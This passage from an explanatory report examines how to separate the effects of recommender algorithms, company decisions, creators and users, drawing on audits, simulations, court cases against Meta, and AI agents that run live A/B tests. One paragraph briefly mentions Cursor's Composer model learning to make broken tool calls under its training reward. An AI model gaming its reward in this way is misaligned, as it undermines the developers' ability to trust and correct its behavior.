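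One way to tell whether an outside actor is adversarial is to ask what they would do if the platform could reward its real goal. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, creators fill their posts with clickbait when the platform ranks by engagement but use none when it ranks by quality. "Adversarial" is a poor description of these creators, because their interests conflict with the platform's goal only because of the metric. The term does fit someone who runs a fake shop, who has nothing useful to offer under either rule and would look for a way to fake quality too.

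This test is hard to apply to real pages. Google's policies often depend on whether someone published a page primarily to manipulate rankings, but nobody can tell that from the page alone. Its rules on third-party content therefore rely on signs such as a named author and editorial oversight. Google would probably act against an unsigned article selling CBD oil on a business news site, but not against a freelancer's original interviews with chefs, although both contain affiliate links. Even when two members of Bevendorff's team sorted websites by hand, they disagreed in seven cases on whether a site was a magazine or a low-effort review farm, and in five on whether it was a review farm or spam.

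Legitimate publishers also dispute what Google counts as spam. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy, and Google called the investigation "misguided" in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*. Under the current policy, Google may rank a suspect third-party section separately from the rest of the site in the European Economic Area, but it applies manual penalties only to results shown elsewhere.

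Martinez suggests judging the content itself. A page passes if its facts remain true, its evidence is genuine, it contains no hidden commands to the model, it discloses commercial interests, and it treats competitors fairly. A creator who games the metric with an honest but provocative question also passes, because the question deceives nobody, even if thousands of such questions make a feed worse.

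Creators and spammers call for different remedies. Lowering the weight on replies removes the creator's reason to provoke people, and may be enough. A spammer will move on to the next signal, so the company also needs detection and penalties. If it applies those penalties to everyone, strict filters against promotion can hurt small publishers who are honestly describing what they sell.

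## Studies that separate the ranking system's effect from users' choices and other causes

Only a company can stop its live recommender from retraining or restore last year's weights. Outside researchers can control things like what an account watches, which feed a volunteer uses or how a simulated platform works. They can often vary one cause while holding some other causes fixed, and so rule out some explanations for what people see.

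### Bots that copy a viewer

Someone who watches many far-right videos on YouTube may be seeking them out or accepting what the site recommends. Viewing records can't show which, because they show what people clicked on but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Testing a bot that blindly follows recommendations can't show which either, because even if the bot ends up with partisan videos, a real person might have chosen even more partisan ones.

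Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They drew 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. They then ran an experiment with each history.

1. Four bots, each logged in, watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. YouTube therefore had the same evidence about the tastes of all four.
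2. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
3. The other three let YouTube choose. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were on each path.

The researchers repeated the experiment an average of 2.61 times per history, which gave 1,304 bot paths. The real people's choices were on average more partisan than the recommendations. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for the random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. Videos' scores on this scale have a standard deviation of 0.08. Each far-right video in the copied history widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so 20 of them would add roughly 0.05. The paths barely differed for people who watched centrist news.

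The result counts against the claim that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 pulled heavy far-right viewers further than their own choices did, but it doesn't show where those choices came from. If a feed had given Ana her taste for quarrels in the spring and researchers then copied her summer history, they would count that taste as her own preference. A bot also has no tastes to change, so this design can't test Stuart Russell's claim that recommenders change their users. Since Ana would have found some of her videos through recommendations, the experiment compares a person using the recommender with the recommender alone.

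Earlier research found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them. This seems to reflect a change in their interests rather than an overreaction by the recommender, because after such bursts, the bots that followed recommendations fell even further behind the real people in partisanship.

Another experiment tested how the software responded when a viewer's behavior changed. Bots followed a far-right viewer's history for 30 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. The sidebar and homepage evidently weight old behavior differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

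Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed months of viewing into two or three days and scored whole channels instead of individual videos. YouTube also made large changes to its recommender in 2019. Nobody outside the company can restore the older version, so the experiment can't show whether complaints about that version were right.

### Changing one action, one position or one author

Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, tested how particular user actions change the homepage on YouTube, Reddit and X. Published weights aren't enough to determine this, because the effect of a like also depends on which posts are available and on the ranking's other goals. On YouTube, likes and watching had the most influence on the topics shown later. On Reddit, nearly all the personalization came from the communities a user had joined. X's homepage responded weakly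 to most actions and moderately to following an account.

If a homepage doesn't respond to an action, that action can't explain what the homepage shows. But such tests don't measure how often real people take each action, and they can leave the cause of a pattern unclear. Habib and colleagues found that X's feed responded differently when users interacted with political content, which they read as evidence that X gave politics a lower priority. Staff could have written a rule lowering its priority, or a model could have learned that interest in one political post poorly predicts interest in the next.

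The top post on a Reddit page usually gets the most comments, but it may be on top because people like commenting on it. To separate the effect of a post's position from that of its quality, Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, used an open copy of Reddit's code to recalculate the scores of posts in the site's largest politics community. When one post's score only just overtakes another's, the posts swap places although almost nothing else about them has changed. By comparing comments on either side of that point, he estimated that moving from second to first place brings a post 43.6 percent more comments. The effect was smaller further down the page.

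*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) holds the content fixed instead. It compares near-duplicate posts by different authors at the same moment in the same custom feed on Bluesky, a social network with an open design. The comparison can show whether unequal exposure is associated with how much exposure each author previously received in that feed. Differences in the text couldn't explain such an association, but other differences between the authors might, such as how many followers they have.

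### Two feeds for the same person

Researchers can also compare the posts that the same person would see under two rankings. In February 2023, researchers auditing Twitter collected the first ten posts from the engagement-ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then rated both sets in random order. Among the political posts, 62 percent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological one. Overall, users said they wanted the ranked posts slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

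Because each person saw both sets, differences between people can't explain the gap. The ratings are also evidence against the claim that the ranking simply gave people the political posts they wanted. The researchers also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and the resulting feed contained less anger than the engagement-ranked one. This suggests that choosing engagement as the target contributed to the anger, although half of the posts available for re-sorting came from the engagement-ranked feed.

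The comparison replaces the whole ranking system. The two feeds differ in which posts the software gathers, what the model predicts and how much weight the firm gives each prediction. Any of these could make the feed angrier, so the audit can attribute the difference to the ranking system but not specifically to the model or the firm.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because X let users choose between the two feeds. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

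Switching to the algorithmic feed had more effect than switching away from it. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Among people who had been on the algorithmic feed, the figure was about 10 percent whether they switched or not. Political attitudes showed the same asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues explain it partly by the fact that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm, so posts from those accounts still appear in the chronological feed afterwards.

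If they are right, finding no effect from switching an algorithm off doesn't show that it never had one. But the experiment randomly assigned only users' new feed, not their old one, so the result could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from those who had left X on its default setting.

### Simulated platforms

If a problem appears on a simulated platform with no ranking, ranking isn't necessary to produce it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a language model to simulate 500 users, each with a biography based on an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, they had sorted themselves by party. Only about 8 percent of links crossed group lines, based on an average score of −0.84 on an index that compares links between groups with links within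 them. The most-followed tenth of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers.

Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform showed each agent ten posts at a time. Five came from accounts the agent followed, and the software chose the other five from heavily reposted content. That is a simple form of engagement ranking, so their statement that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms isn't quite true.

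A variant that showed those other five posts in reverse chronological order is better evidence. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 if one person has them all. The coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but the agents still favored their own party as strongly as before. In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality in attention but wasn't needed for partisan sorting.

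In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg (2026) found that much simpler agents also sort themselves into like-minded communities, even though they leave a community only when almost everyone in it disagrees with them. Once a community becomes slightly unbalanced, a few members of the minority leave, which isolates the rest and drives more of them out. Adding personalization sometimes reduced segregation, because agents who saw more agreeable posts were less likely to leave. So segregation on a platform isn't in itself evidence that the ranking system caused it. Testing whether real communities separate this way would require data from those communities.

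Simulations that use language models carry the additional risk that their results can depend on how researchers set them up, including how they format the prompts. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or defect. Presenting the same character description in a different format changed one model's rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points and another's by 1 point. In a simulated echo chamber, the measures of polarization depended on how the researchers arranged the network. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and found the same broad patterns, which suggests that those patterns don't depend on the choice of model, but they could still depend on the wording of the prompts.

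Researchers can tie a simulation more closely to a real platform by fitting it to data. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, did this with retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In simplified form, their model is

expected retweets = posts seen × chance of retweeting a post once seen

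Ranking affects the first factor and users' behavior the second, so the researchers could change either one alone. In simulations, a chronological feed reduced the segregation of audiences, while prompts encouraging people to think about accuracy left it essentially unchanged. The model described each month's retweets better than assuming a repeat of the previous month, except in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. It reproduced the month-to-month changes in segregation only moderately well (correlation 0.61).

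The main weakness of Pisani and colleagues' study is that its data contain retweets but not views. If Ana retweets an outlet three times, she may have seen 30 of its posts and retweeted 10 percent, or seen 60 and retweeted 5 percent. Pisani and colleagues used each person's earlier retweets to estimate how many posts that person saw. Their separation of the ranking system's effect from users' choices therefore depends partly on an assumption that can't be tested with retweets alone.

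### Experiments on open platforms

Bluesky lets anyone publish a custom feed with its own ranking rule, and other users can subscribe to it. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that this lets outside researchers control how real posts are ranked for real users, which they have rarely been able to do. They work through a design for such a trial on Bluesky but do not report results.

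With this kind of access, researchers could separate the effect of a model from the effect of the weights that people attach to its predictions, which the comparison between X's two feeds could not do. They could use the same predictions for all their subscribers but multiply the reply weight by ten for a random half. If that half saw more quarrels, the weight would be the cause, because the model would be the same for everyone.

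*Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a working Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers and can randomly assign users to different algorithms. Its developers caution that people who use Bluesky, or this feed, may be too unusual for the results to apply elsewhere. They also expect comparing designs post by post to be difficult, since moving one post up moves others down.

Researchers can use a browser extension to rerank a volunteer's feed on a closed platform. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, describes one that ran for ten days before the 2024 US presidential election. An extension can reorder, label or hide the posts it receives, but it can't change how the platform chose them.

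Condom-Tibau and colleagues use their own judgment to rate seven research designs on nine properties, each on a three-point scale. Surveys, mock platforms and simulations score high on control and low on realism. Experiments on live platforms are realistic, but their participants influence one another, which can hide part of an effect. Companies' A/B tests have the same problem.

### What outsiders leave fixed

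No outsider can randomize a firm's decisions. The algorithmic feed in these studies results from both the trained models and every variant the company chose to keep. To isolate the effect of this selection loop, someone would have to make the company launch a random sample of its candidate variants instead of the winners, or compare the winners with the candidates it rejected. Companies can let academics help design experiments, but company staff run them and the company decides which ones to allow.

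Creators pose a different problem because they have already adapted to the current ranking. The chronological feeds in the Twitter audit consisted of posts by people who knew that most of their audience used the ranked feed. Suppose that 40 percent of political posts would have expressed anger if Twitter had never ranked by engagement. Ranking would then have raised the share by 22 percentage points, to 62 percent, but the audit would have detected only the 10-point difference between the two feeds, because the other 12 points would be present in both.

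Giving a chronological feed to one user, or even a few thousand, doesn't undo this adaptation, because creators still write for everyone else. The YouTube bots all drew on the same supply of videos. Pisani and colleagues' model treats politicians' and news outlets' posts as fixed, so those accounts can't respond when the simulated ranking changes. Researchers can use a custom feed on Bluesky to introduce a new rule, but unless the feed becomes popular, creators will ignore it as they would a small A/B test.

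When causes interact, they raise a problem that better access wouldn't solve. Suppose the top post on Reddit gets 300 comments and the second gets 100, and that first place multiplies any post's comments by 1.436, as Moehring estimates. There are two ways to explain the gap of 200.

- Take away the top post's position but keep its content, and it gets 209 comments. Position accounts for 91 of the 200, or 46 percent.
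- Take away its content but keep its position, by putting the other post in first place, and the comments fall to 144. Content accounts for 156 of the 200, or 78 percent.

The two shares add up to 124 percent because removing either cause also removes what the two produce together, as in the earlier example of freezing training and creators' posts. Claiming that "ranking caused 46 percent of the gap" is therefore incomplete without specifying what happened to the content.

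A ranking rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of the follower network. In the simulations in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), ranking followed accounts' posts by popularity gave a disproportionate share of attention to creators who already had many followers. The same rule favored well-connected creators less strongly on a randomly connected network. Researchers therefore can't measure the rule's effect once and apply the result to every platform.

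### Internal logs and documents

A company's experiment log may list what outsiders can't observe, including the variants tested, their results and which ones the company launched. Suppose ten variants raised comments and lowered satisfaction, ten others did the reverse, and the company launched nine from the first group but only one from the second. That would be strong evidence of selection for comments, whatever the model had learned. A log with dates could also show whether satisfaction fell after a launch, after a model update or at neither time.

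Company documents can show why a decision was made. The records from Facebook and TikTok show staff weighing safety changes against engagement, which no comparison of two feeds could have revealed. A memo can also identify the option a company rejected, which is often what an investigator needs to compare with the option it chose.

But a company's records cover only what it chose to study. Cailin O'Connor, who researches how technology companies influence science, describes newly released court documents about Meta in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026). In them, employees complain that company lawyers were trying to block or redesign a study of young people's social and emotional lives. The employees ask whether a version with questions only about positive outcomes would be approved, and whether they have understood correctly that "legal will not approve a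 longitudinal study of any kind".

Such a study would follow the same people over time, so it could detect slow harms that a short A/B test misses. If lawyers prevent it, the absence of harmful findings in the company's files is weak evidence that no harm occurred. The messages O'Connor quotes give the researchers' side of the dispute, and the lawyers may have described their objections differently.

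The documents that become public are also a selected sample, because employees leak what troubles them, lawyers seek what helps their case, and companies publish what reflects well on them. O'Connor says thousands more documents in the Meta case remain undisclosed. If eight of ten leaked memos show a company choosing engagement over safety, it may have made that choice in most of its decisions or in only eight of four hundred. Even when a leaked memo is good evidence of the decision it records, it can be poor evidence of how often the company decided that way.

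The table shows how each design treats the four possible sources of a change in what people see.

| Design | Model | Firm | Outside actors | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots that copy a viewer | Tested together with the firm's settings | Tested together with the model | Same supply of videos for every bot | Real choices replaced by recommendations, but past tastes stay |
| Tests of single actions | Its response is visible, mixed with the firm's rules | Can't be separated from the model | Not controlled | One action varies at a time |
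| Ranked feed against chronological feed | Switched on or off with the firm's weights | Switched on or off with the model | Already adapted to the ranked feed | Same people, or random groups, but they keep the accounts they follow |
| Simulation without engagement ranking | Absent | Absent, since researchers set the rules | Simulated | Simulated |
| Model fitted to real data | Exposure varies, without separating model from firm | Exposure varies, without separating firm from model | Posts taken as given | Behavior varies separately from exposure |
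| Experiment on an open platform | Can vary while the weights stay fixed | Replaced by the researchers, who can vary the weights | Little reason to adapt to a small feed | Random groups of volunteers |
| Internal logs and documents | Can date updates and record their effects | Direct evidence of what it tested, kept and rejected | Visible only if the company studied them | Visible only if the company studied them |

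## Blaming "the algorithm" for decisions made by people

A company's records can help show which process made a product worse, but they may not show who could have prevented the harm, and they can't settle who should be held responsible for it. In public arguments about "the algorithm", people often treat these three questions as one.

The people who cause a problem may not be the ones who could have prevented it. If creators' provocations caused the fall in satisfaction in the earlier example, no single creator could have prevented it, because thousands of others would have carried on. The company could have prevented it by lowering the weight on replies. Whether the company should answer for the decline also depends on what its staff knew, what it had told users and what a company owes its users.

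A company may have to answer even for harm it couldn't have prevented. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. A company can also answer for harm in ways other than paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and points to philosophers who are more interested in answerability, roughly the duty to explain what one did and why.

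### The scapegoat and the many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. The problem of many hands is that it is hard to assign responsibility for an outcome many people helped to produce. Developers can dismiss bugs as unavoidable. People can make the computer a scapegoat by blaming it as if it were a moral agent. And companies can own software without accepting liability for it.

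Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier machines, and the error messages were too cryptic to warn operators of the danger. Blaming the computer leaves out the people who could have prevented the overdoses.

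The same complaint applies to a feed. Saying that "the algorithm" promoted the jab at cyclists leaves out the people who decided to predict replies, set their weight at 5, and approved the launch. People at Facebook chose to give some reshares 30 points, and people at TikTok chose to withhold a safety change from a tenth of the app's US users. Blaming "the algorithm" also makes it easy to forget that there were alternatives.

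Several parties can together produce an outcome that none of them wanted. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan discusses online ads that show earwax or toenail fungus, which he thinks almost certainly come from optimizing for clicks. So few people click on any ad that the ad system counts a disgusting one as a success if 0.1 percent click on it out of morbid curiosity. It doesn't count the people who leave the page at once. Advertisers have learned to exploit this, and the publishers whose sites carry the ads have little power to change it. The company that runs the ad system could most easily prevent the problem, by counting those departures, even if none of its staff approved the ads.

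Blaming software has a practical defense. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that a corporation's application is easier to identify, criticize and reprogram than a crowd of anonymous people who harm one another online. This is a good reason to look first at the part that someone can change. But criticism changes a program only if it reaches the people who can edit it, so this is a better argument for blaming the company than for blaming the algorithm.

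It can also be accurate to say that a model did something its makers didn't choose. Cursor's staff designed the reward and noticed what had gone wrong, but they never decided that Composer should make broken tool calls. Training produced that behavior. Saying so isn't scapegoating, because it describes the process without excusing the company.

### The users' choices

Platforms reply that people choose whom to follow and what to click. Some evidence supports them, including the YouTube experiment in which heavy viewers of far-right videos chose more partisan material than the site recommended. There is also a principled argument against overruling users. Narayanan imagines someone proposing that Facebook favor work-related posts during office hours. An engineer might reply that people may secretly want to goof off at work, and that the company has no business deciding otherwise. The engineer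 might add that if users do want the change, the algorithm will learn this from their behavior.

That last step is the weak one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examined it in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which models a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their engagement. Its users are partly impulsive and partly deliberate, so they sometimes keep watching when, on reflection, they would rather stop.

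A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Ana opens an app to read a message, and a video starts. Each video gives her 1 unit of enjoyment but takes up time worth 2 units to her, so she loses 1 unit per video. She closes the app as soon as she stops to think. After each video, however, there is a probability p that the next one draws her in before she does. The average number of videos she watches is

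1 / (1 − p)

which is 2 videos when p = 0.5 and 10 when p = 0.9. On average, the more absorbing app gets five times the viewing and costs her 10 units instead of 2.

Now suppose each video is worth 3 units to her, and she deliberately watches the ten that interest her. She gains 10 units. The company counts ten videos in either case, so it can't tell from the count whether she is better or worse off.

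Kleinberg and colleagues show that the effect of rising engagement on users' welfare depends on how the content changed. Better videos can raise both, while videos that are merely harder to stop watching can raise engagement and lower welfare. This partly clears the platforms, because a company could make its users unhappy by honestly misreading their behavior. But it also undermines the defense that users got what they wanted. A user's decision to keep watching does help cause her lost evening, but it is poor evidence that she wanted to spend the evening that way.

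Companies also decide which evidence of users' preferences to train on. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, although they also had survey answers and thumbs-up ratings, because they had far more viewing data. Surveys can mislead too, since people may say they want documentaries and then enjoy watching football. Still, when a company has both kinds of evidence and trains on only one, the company has made that decision, not its users.

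### How much engineers control

Narayanan argues that algorithms are "not the enemy", which seems to shift the blame from software to people. But Narayanan also argues that engineers have "very little" control over the effects of recommendation algorithms, which seems to excuse the people too.

One defense of ranking in general is that people can't read everything. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. A chronological feed is also an algorithm, and it too favors people who already have a large following. Narayanan objects to optimizing for engagement, which is one of many possible targets.

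The second claim is about what happens after a company has chosen its target. In one of Narayanan's simulations, a post normally reaches most of a network. Making users 10 percent less likely to see the post when it appears in their feeds barely changes its reach, but a 20 percent reduction cuts it to a tenth. An engineer adjusting that setting would struggle to predict the result.

The claims are therefore compatible, because a company can control what it optimizes for without controlling the results. Narayanan also thinks Facebook's engineers chose to give themselves few controls, because they wanted the system to be neutral between kinds of content and trusted the data more than their own judgment about what should do well. As a result, the same optimization applied to health information and entertainment.

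The claims are still in some tension, because if the effects are so hard to predict, it is hard to be confident that a different target would work better. Facebook's formula for meaningful interaction was supposed to be an improvement, and Narayanan says the public has been exposed only to recommendation algorithms that optimize for engagement. His evidence therefore supports the criticism of engagement more strongly than it supports any replacement.

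A company that can't predict what a change will do still has control if it can measure the results and reverse the change. Unpredictability is therefore a better excuse for Facebook's launch of its formula in 2018 than for its decision to keep the heavy weight on reshares until 2020, after its own staff had warned about the effects.

### Recommendations as the company's own act

American courts apply two rules when deciding who acted, and these rules affect how everyone describes the cause of a harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment protects a platform's own expression. A plaintiff who blames a harmful post will probably lose, so plaintiffs have good reason to blame something the company did.

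In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. The majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves the judgment to an AI tool. A typical feed falls between these cases, since users' behavior trains the forecasts and employees set the weights.

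Later that year, a federal appeals court applied *Moody* in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" shown in a video that TikTok recommended to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect the company from her mother's claims about it. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if Nylah had searched for the video. Its ruling only allowed the case to proceed and did not find that the recommendation caused her death.

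A platform can't easily claim its ranking as its own content in one case and deny that in the next. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes the underlying theory that the more a feed counts as the platform's own content, the less Section 230 protects it and the more the First Amendment does. Under either law, it makes little difference whether a weight, a trained model or an A/B test put a video at the top.

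### Design as the cause

In the best-known trial of 2026, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, the plaintiffs blamed several design features rather than any one post or video: infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendation systems that kept selecting material to hold a user's attention.

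In a pretrial order, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) allowed Meta to argue that content had caused K.G.M.'s injuries. But Judge Carolyn Kuhl found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether features that draw people into compulsive viewing were a "substantial factor" in those injuries. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that jurors heard repeated instructions not to consider content.

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles Superior Court jury found that Meta had been negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. (*Verdict Form*, 2026). It reached a similar verdict on YouTube. The jurors split 10 to 2, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, as cited by MLex. They awarded $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 percent and Google 30 percent.

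Judge Kuhl upheld the verdict in June. She found substantial evidence that Meta's features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

Legally, this means the evidence about design was enough to support the verdict. It is hard to believe as a complete account of the cause, because people wouldn't become addicted to infinite scroll if it only showed them tax forms. Features and content probably work together, much as a post's position and its quality do on Reddit. The court left content out because of Section 230, and nobody had shown by experiment that content made no difference.

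Courts also disagree on whether plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by describing the harm as a matter of design. According to the law firm Benesch, a federal court dismissed some negligent design claims against social media companies under that law, and a Massachusetts court has questioned the federal court's reasoning. In Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, the law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of the trials, says that redesigning social media may help some victims but will almost certainly harm other communities that rely on it and had no voice in the trial. His objection concerns the remedy, so even if he is right, the design may still have harmed K.G.M.

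In New Mexico's case against Meta, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August 2026 that the company had created a public nuisance and that its platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among teenagers, according to Tech Policy Press. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that the features he named included endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations. Despite naming recommendations, he refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, but he did order it to pay $567 million into a fund, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

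Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The comparison suits a public nuisance case because a factory's owner can be responsible for smoke regardless of which furnace produced it. An engineer who wants to reduce the harm still has to find which part of the platform causes it.

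European regulators can act without tracing one person's injury to one feature. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a program that rewarded people for activities such as watching videos. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender, so it too treated ranking as part of the design. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes any final decision.

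### What the company said and left unsaid

Some of the claims concern a failure to warn rather than ranking or design. The K.G.M. jury also found that Meta had failed to warn users of the danger, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm. Meta could have prevented that part of the harm without changing the software.

In the first phase of the New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct, including deception, rather than as a publisher.

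Tennessee accused Meta of concealing harm to young people's mental health. At the trial in August 2026, a Meta safety executive said she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but believed there was no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. The case settled without a verdict on whether Meta had hidden anything. *Internal Meta documents were at the center* (Hall, 2026) describes the settlement as a record for the state.

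Tennessee was part of a larger agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, with more than $1 billion for Texas in a separate deal. A federal judge signed the main agreement on August 26, according to PPC Land (2026). It did not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). But the second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, after Meta settled on October 30 and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2.

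### What legal findings add to a causal attribution

Jurors answer a coarser question than an investigator would ask. "Design or operation" covers the ranking formula, the autoplay setting and the decision to launch either one, so the K.G.M. verdict doesn't show which of them the jurors had in mind. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The jurors could have answered yes whether they thought Instagram's design accounted for a tenth of the harm or nine tenths. The 70 and 30 percent shares don't measure causal effects either, because a court has to divide the damages into shares that add up to 100 percent, and the effects of removing each cause often add up to more. The jury also judged what happened to one woman, which is little evidence about the average user.

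The evidence from a trial can be more useful than the verdict, because a court can compel a company to produce documents and witnesses that outside researchers could not obtain. Instagram's top data scientist told the Tennessee jury that the company aimed to increase the number of teenagers' sessions, not their time in the app, though he admitted that their time had been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. If that is right, the extra time could be a side effect of selecting for sessions, and access to Instagram's experiment log could help to check this.

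Legal remedies may also produce new evidence. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists changes for users under 18, including a two-hour daily limit, a block on overnight use, hidden like counts and an optional non-personalized feed. Meta has six months to make the changes, and an independent auditor will have extensive access to information. If teenagers' sleep or mood improves afterwards, that would be some evidence that the old design was harming them. It would not show which feature was responsible, because several will change at about the same time. Teenagers who choose the non-personalized feed may also differ from those who don't. To isolate the effect of personalized ranking, Meta would have to offer the non-personalized feed to a randomly chosen group first, and nothing in the published list of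 terms requires this.

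## AI agents that run the experiments themselves

In the cases described so far, people decided which versions of a product to test and which to keep. Several companies now give much of that work to AI agents, which study past experiments, propose changes, have them tested on live users and use the results to plan the next round. It is harder to separate the model's optimizing from the firm's when the experiments are run by an AI system that improves with each one.

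### Kuaishou's A/B Agent

Kuaishou, which runs the OneRec video recommender, also sells goods through its short videos. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to raise those sales by changing how the app selects and ranks what it shows.

1. Software breaks the reports of past experiments into short entries. Each entry records why a team tried a change, how the change worked, its settings, its results and its risks. The entries form a tree, sorted by type of business, place in the app, stage of the recommendation process and objective.
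2. When someone requests an improvement, the agent searches the tree for exact terms and for similar ideas, and favors entries from nearby branches.
3. A language model writes new strategies with specific settings. Judging agents, also language models, score them, and the system picks the highest scorer that meets its constraints.
4. Automatic checks and human experts review the strategy. The experts can block it if it poses a risk to the system as a whole, but they don't edit it or judge its benefits.
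5. The strategy runs on 10 percent of live traffic, alongside a control group of the same size.
6. The agent scores the outcome and compares it with the version it came from and with the alternatives. It then adjusts the settings or tries a different approach, and files the result in the tree whether or not the strategy worked.

The loop ends when the gains level off, the budget for experiments runs out or the guardrails prevent further tests. The score in step 6 is

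U = Σ wⱼρⱼΔyⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖΔyₖ)

The first sum covers the core metrics and the second the guardrail metrics. Δy is the measured change, w is the metric's importance, and ρ ranges from 0 to 1, with lower values for less trustworthy measurements. λ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the max, a loss on a guardrail metric counts against a strategy, but a gain does not count in its favor.

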